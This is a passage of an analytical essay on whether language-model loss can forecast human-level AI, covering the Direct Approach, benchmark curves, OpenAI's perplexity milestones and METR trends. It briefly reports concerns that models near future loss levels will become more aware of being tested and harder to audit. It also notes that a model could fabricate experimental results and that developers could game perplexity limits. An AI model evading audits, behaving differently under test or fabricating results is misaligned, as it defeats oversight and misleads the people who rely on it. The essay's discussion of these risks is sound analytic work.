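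Liu compared the constant with other estimates of the entropy of English. At 4.5 characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is 0.54 bits per character, while most estimates from compression and guessing games cluster around 0.8 bits, a difference of about 0.8 nats per token. Most of those estimates are upper bounds, so they don't prove that 0.54 is too low, and some of the difference may come from the text and the tokenizer. But a tokenizer that splits the same text into 0.2% more tokens lowers a loss of 1.8 nats per token by about 0.0036, which is enough to use up the margin, and real tokenizers differ by far more than 0.2%.

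### Does passing for a scientist make a model one?

The Direct Approach assumes that if no judge can tell a model's text from human text, the model is no worse at a job than the people it imitates, because a good judge could use a worse model's mistakes to identify it. Barnett and Besiroglu compare this to Alan Turing's imitation game, his proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether it can pass for a person.

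This argument is more convincing than the older thresholds because its target is stricter. In the invented example of the previous sections, 5% of tokens depended on reasoning, and a model could be far worse than a person at predicting those tokens and still have a lower overall loss. A reducible loss of 0.0035 nats, or 0.005 bits, rules this out. Even if all of it fell on the reasoning tokens, the model would average only 0.1 bits of avoidable surprisal on each.

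A less attentive judge weakens the argument because the model can pass with a higher loss. With a slowdown of 250, the model may have a reducible loss of 0.088 nats, or 0.13 bits. If all of that loss falls on reasoning tokens, it comes to 2.5 bits each, so the model could typically give the right step about a sixth of the probability it should. Such a model might pass the test while reasoning badly, because the judge misses more than 99% of the evidence. In the forecast, a less attentive judge moves the expected date of capable AI earlier, but it should instead reduce our trust in the test. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time, which would help but would also lower the slowdown factor and make the forecast date much later.

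The argument is strongest for jobs whose whole result is in the text. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of long, original programs that compile and run like those on the code-sharing site GitHub. Scientific papers are different because they report on experiments. A model could write a paper with realistic results from an experiment that nobody ran. Even an ideal judge could not detect the fabrication, because that judge only compares the text with other papers and doesn't check whether the experiment took place.

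Several forum critics raised versions of this problem. One wrote that most science requires looking at the world and that text alone might not contain the necessary patterns. Barnett agreed, and explained that the method aims to predict when models will reason reliably over long texts. Barnett also questioned the further assumption that transformative AI would follow soon after. Another critic noted that important new papers go beyond everything written before, so a model might learn only to restate what is known. Barnett replied that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggests that they learn how to produce such texts rather than just copy them.

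The length of the test may also be the wrong measure of a job if it counts only the finished product. An equation that describes a law of nature is short, but finding it takes a long chain of thought. Similarly, a 5,000-token paper can summarize years of work that it doesn't show.

Web text is also a poor substitute for scientific work. Hoffmann's formula describes models trained on internet text, and Barnett had no comparable data for scientific writing. One critic asked what would happen if developers ran out of scientific papers and kept adding other text. The overall loss would keep falling, but the model might not get better at science. Barnett considered the method more important than the numbers and hoped someone would supply better data.

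### An upper bound in an age of other training methods

Barnett and Besiroglu stress that the reverse of their assumption is false, since a program can play Go far better than any person and still be easy to recognize as a program. Their method gives an upper bound on the compute needed to build a capable system, because developers may find an easier way than imitating people almost perfectly. Sempere wanted them to make this point more prominent and summarized the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

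Models have since become capable, but their text is still not hard to recognize. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and shortened relative clauses, and it linked such features to reading effort. The effects varied between models and were smaller in essays than in conversations. A judge who knew these patterns could identify a model's text fairly quickly, even if the content was good.

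Like any threshold on loss, the method also does not account for training after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The Direct Approach would assign both models the same k-performance.

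Liu used the method to argue against imitation as the route to human-level AI. With a slowdown of 10, GPT-4 should pass for human over about 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, and a model that could pass for human over that length would take about 2 billion times the compute to train. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, that model would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would need something beyond a scaled-up GPT, such as better data or a better design. That conclusion has held up so far, for the same reasons that Gwern's compute estimate was too high.

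The people behind the forecast did not rely on it much. Barnett wrote at the start that the framework would most likely prove useless for predicting transformative AI, though possibly better than the alternatives. According to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu later expected it in 2045 or after, at least 16 years later than the interactive model's median. This is one co-author's opinion and doesn't refute the method.

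A more direct test would apply the method to tasks that machines have already mastered. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. Researchers could measure how closely models of different sizes imitate expert players, then calculate the compute at which a judge could no longer tell model from expert over a whole game. They could compare that figure with the compute developers needed to match those players. The upper bound would be useful for forecasting if it were a few times too high in every game, but it would be little help in predicting when a model can do the job if the error varied by orders of magnitude from game to game. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

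## Can loss be tied to human ability through tasks on which people are scored?

The Direct Approach depends on how quickly people recognize a model's writing, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. A more ordinary way to estimate a task-equivalent loss is to use a test that people have already taken, which doesn't require them to guess tokens or judge texts. A researcher gives the test to several models whose losses are known and plots a curve of score against loss. The task-equivalent loss for that test is the loss at which the curve reaches the human score. The researcher can then use a scaling law to convert it into an amount of compute.

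### Fitting test scores to loss

Tasks can link loss to human ability only if models with the same loss get about the same score, whatever else differs between them. Early evidence suggested that they do. In 2022, researchers tested models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language and reasoning tests, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Perplexity strongly predicted the scores, regardless of model size. In 2024, another team plotted many models' average benchmark scores against their loss in bits per character and found a nearly linear relationship.

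Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used the relationship between loss and benchmark scores to make a forecast. It covers 11 model designs in 36 sizes, with training compute spanning five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calculated each loss from the model's size and amount of training data using a scaling law, rather than measuring it. It then expressed the loss as "scaled compute", the compute that would give the same loss if divided optimally between model size and data. A model that is too big for its training data therefore has a lower scaled compute than the compute used to train it.

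Epoch AI then fitted S-shaped curves to the scores. A simple curve of this kind has the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(k · (L − L0)))

where L is the loss, L0 the loss at which a model gets half the points, and k the steepness. Scores stay near zero while the loss is well above L0, rise quickly around it, and flatten out near 100%.

To check the method, Epoch AI fitted the curves without the strongest models' results and then predicted those results. For average scores on BIG-Bench and on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average for models with up to ten times the compute of those in the fit. Errors grew as compute went further beyond the range in the fit. By extending the BIG-Bench curve, Epoch AI estimated that models would reach 80%, the score it treated as human-level, at around 6 × 10^25 calculations of scaled compute, with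 about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26.

Under the previous section's approximation of the Chinchilla formula, those two amounts of compute correspond to reducible losses of about 0.115 and 0.083 nats per token. The difference of 0.03 nats is about as large as the standard error of the constant in the corrected formula, so any absolute figure for the human-level loss on BIG-Bench would be too imprecise to be useful. The forecast mostly avoids this problem because it uses the same formula to place the models on the axis and to read off the answer, so errors in the constant cancel. But this makes loss only an intermediate step, and the result ties a human score to compute rather than to loss.

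The forecast was fairly accurate. Google's first report on its Gemini models, from December 2023, listed GPT-4 at 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder tasks. By Liu's figure, GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 calculations, a third of Epoch AI's central estimate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before it answered, which raises scores without changing the base model's loss.

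An average of 80% doesn't mean that a model matches people on every task. Epoch AI's curves predicted scores on more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks with an error below 10%, but the errors on some others were much larger, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Models catch up with people at a different loss on each task. A model could reach the human average by scoring much higher than people on factual recall while still failing at something most people find easy.

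### OpenAI's list of abilities and losses

The best-known attempt to put abilities on a loss axis is the November 2026 post by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the values, which OpenAI measured on a held-out sample of its own source code. The chart shows log-perplexity, which according to Raschka is the loss in nats per token. The table adds the conversions.

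| Model | Nats per token | Bits per token | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.69 | fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| current models | below 0.80 | below 1.15 | below 2.23 | large jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics |
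| a newer model | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.14 | breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 | 1.97–2.01 | further major abilities, which Pachocki can't name |

Code is much easier to predict than prose because programs repeat the same names and brackets. The gap between a perplexity of 2 on OpenAI's code and the 60 or more that people got on web text therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is far beyond human ability. A fair comparison would need programmers to predict the same code token by token. Nobody appears to have tried this, and outsiders can't because the code is private. An OpenAI engineer who had worked on the code would probably do much better than a stranger, so the result would depend heavily on who took the test.

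The abilities in the last column aren't human scores either. They include fluent conversation, which nearly everyone manages, and mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. Placing a person on this axis would require a test that both people and these models had taken. The post lists what OpenAI judged, in hindsight, to have become possible around certain losses.

Pachocki regards training as compression. On this view, a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large collection of data, and the techniques that turn a base model into a product mostly harness that intelligence. Benchmarks for particular tasks soon become useless because models get nearly everything right. Perplexity, however, has remained the same measure for years and, in Pachocki's account, has reliably signaled new abilities. It would also keep working if AI systems took over much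 of the development process.

The urgency comes from results in mathematics. According to KIberblick's summary, soon after OpenAI switched to a model at around 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects that between 0.68 and 0.70 current methods of auditing models will degrade further and models will become more aware of being tested. OpenAI's post therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

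Such a limit can be sensible even if nobody knows what a model at a loss of 0.69 will be able to do, and that ignorance is part of the reason for stopping there. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, take this position in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They aren't much troubled that perplexity isn't tied to concrete evaluations or that nobody knows how low it can go, because they think developers should slow down now anyway. But a forecaster who wants to know when models will match people at a given job can't ignore either problem.

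The significance of a drop in loss depends on the floor. If the entropy of OpenAI's code is 0.60 nats per token, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the reducible loss. If the entropy is 0.30, the same drop would remove only 15%. With the exponent of the Chinchilla formula, the drop would take about 40 times the compute in the first case and about 3 times in the second. Pachocki acknowledges that near the floor, small improvements in loss would correspond to large jumps in ability.

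### The break in early 2026

The sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, would bring Pachocki's next window forward. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, compared with 2.7 years at the earlier rate of 0.022. Their fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

The sevenfold difference is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because they had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's were almost flat. METR cautions that the two companies measured on different data, so their losses can't be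 compared directly.

Others questioned what the bend means. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the fast decline comes from clearing a backlog of research, it will end when the backlog is cleared, and forecasts that extend the steep line will give dates that are too early. gw offered this as the default explanation but didn't claim it was certain. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

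The Epoch Capabilities Index and the METR Capability Index show no break at the point where loss began falling several times faster. If loss set a model's ability, the scores should have started rising faster too. In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll describes, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use a long output, for example to reason before answering. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indexes let models write as much as they like, so steady gains in that skill could have raised the scores while loss was flat, and weaker gains since then could have hidden the effect of falling loss.

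METR labels the note as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. The indexes could also miss some abilities, since they consist of existing benchmarks and Pachocki was most impressed by the ability to solve problems that no benchmark contained.

### One loss, many levels of ability

The evidence is much better for the opposite case, in which ability rose while loss barely changed. Techkoll quotes Kaplan as writing that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index and almost no change in loss. One example is the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 in the previous section. Another is GPT-5.2, which scores 152 on the index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, 25 points more than GPT-4o, although its base model had almost the same loss as GPT-4's.

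Pachocki accepts that reasoning step by step improves ability drastically without lowering perplexity. Someone who wants to tie loss to ability could reply that loss measures a model's potential, which later training brings out. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge. On this view, a given loss would set a ceiling on ability, and one could look for the loss whose ceiling is at the human level.

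Nobody has found a ceiling on the ability that later training can produce at a given base-model loss. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI built better and better models from base models with nearly the same loss, and the ability scores didn't level off. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's base models into an AI researcher better than any person. If that is right, the ceiling at current losses is already above human level for one of the hardest jobs, and finding it would be of little help in forecasting when models will reach that level.

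Ivanov measured how fast the relationship between loss and ability changes, using a linear formula that predicts a reasoning model's index score from the base model's log-perplexity and the release date. Across 19 open-weight models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, these two inputs explain 90% of the variation in scores. Loss therefore carries information about ability, provided the release date is also known.

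In the formula, scores rise 13.3 points a year overall and 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, which leaves 6.4 points a year from falling loss. The loss needed for any fixed score therefore rises each year by 6.9/6.4, or about 1.1, times as much as the models' loss falls. A forecaster who determined the human-level loss once and kept it fixed would expect models to take about twice as long to reach human level as they would. At the ends of Ivanov's confidence interval, the expected wait would be 1.5 to 4 times the actual one. The calculation assumes that gains from later training continue at the same pace and that closed models drift as open-weight ones do.

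The drift also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of progress and finds that three sped up around the time developers began to rely on reasoning and reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on the benchmark WeirdML, kept improving at a steady rate. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, the loss that matches human performance on the other three measures has been rising quickly, while the loss for WeirdML has changed much less.

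Abilities are uneven even among models from the same month. KIberblick reports results from SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that tests coding agents in a simulated company. The best agents passed nearly two-thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. That same autumn, OpenAI's models were solving famous mathematical problems. A single loss value therefore can't represent human level in both mathematics and office programming.

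The less accurate of two models can have the lower loss on the same questions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a January 2026 paper, shows that the model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose each question has two possible answers. One model always gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so its top guess is always right and its loss is 0.74 bits. Another gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 30% on the tenth. Its loss is 0.19 bits, but it gets one question in ten wrong. Most tests with human scores measure how often answers are right, and the first model does better on that measure.

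### What the route offers a forecaster

Forecasters want to know the human-level loss before any model reaches it, because they are trying to predict when that will happen. The procedure gives a firm answer only after a model has reached it. Epoch AI's curves require some models that already do reasonably well on the test, and Epoch AI warns that steep rises in the curves make it hard to predict far ahead from weak models alone.

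An invented example on OpenAI's scale shows why. People score 80% on a new test, and a model with a loss of 0.90 scores 1%. If the S-curve has a steepness k of 80, models will reach 80% at a loss of about 0.825. If k is 40, they will reach it at 0.75. The 1% result fits both curves, and testing weaker models wouldn't help because they would score roughly zero on either. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell before 2026, the two losses are 3.4 years apart. At the faster recent rate, they are six months apart. For abilities that no model shows at all, there isn't even a 1% score to fit a curve to. One participant in an online discussion asked which loss would correspond to innovative research in neuroscience, and how anybody could know before reaching it.

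A threshold also has to hold across different texts and tokenizers. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its models would look closer to any common limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. The problem can also arise within a single company. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts exactly as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference could hide more than two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, so the tokenizer change might explain some of the flat stretch.

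The choice of text matters less for comparing models than for setting a loss threshold. Ord pointed out that developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, which would make them look better on a sample of code. Ivanov's result barely changed with the kind of text. But a threshold of 0.76 on OpenAI's code has no known equivalent on web text, where most scaling laws apply. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Someone would then have to run the older models on it to carry the list of abilities over to the new dataset.

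Developers could also game a threshold once it had consequences. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expected that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity with only trivial damage to useful abilities. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible metrics would be easier to game. Larsen and colleagues describe subtler cases, in which a company switches to a training objective other than next-token prediction, or trains on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo, and it might be unclear whether this counts as cheating. Either way, forecasters could no longer take a high loss as a sign of a weak model.

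Forecasts can also use human results directly, without first relating them to loss. METR measures how long human experts take to complete tasks, then estimates the task length at which AI agents succeed half the time. KIberblick reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. The measure is already on a human scale, and it includes gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning that loss leaves out. It also has weaknesses, such as the need for ever longer tasks. But a forecaster who can extend this trend needs a loss threshold only if loss is easier to predict than task length.

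Loss can often be used to predict test scores for models slightly beyond existing ones. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could predict the next model's loss from its planned compute, then read the expected score off a curve fitted to recent models that had similar post-training. Epoch AI's error was 6 percentage points for predictions up to ten times beyond the known compute, which suggests how well this might work for a broad average of tests. The curve would need refitting for each generation and would be least reliable for skills that no current model comes close to having.
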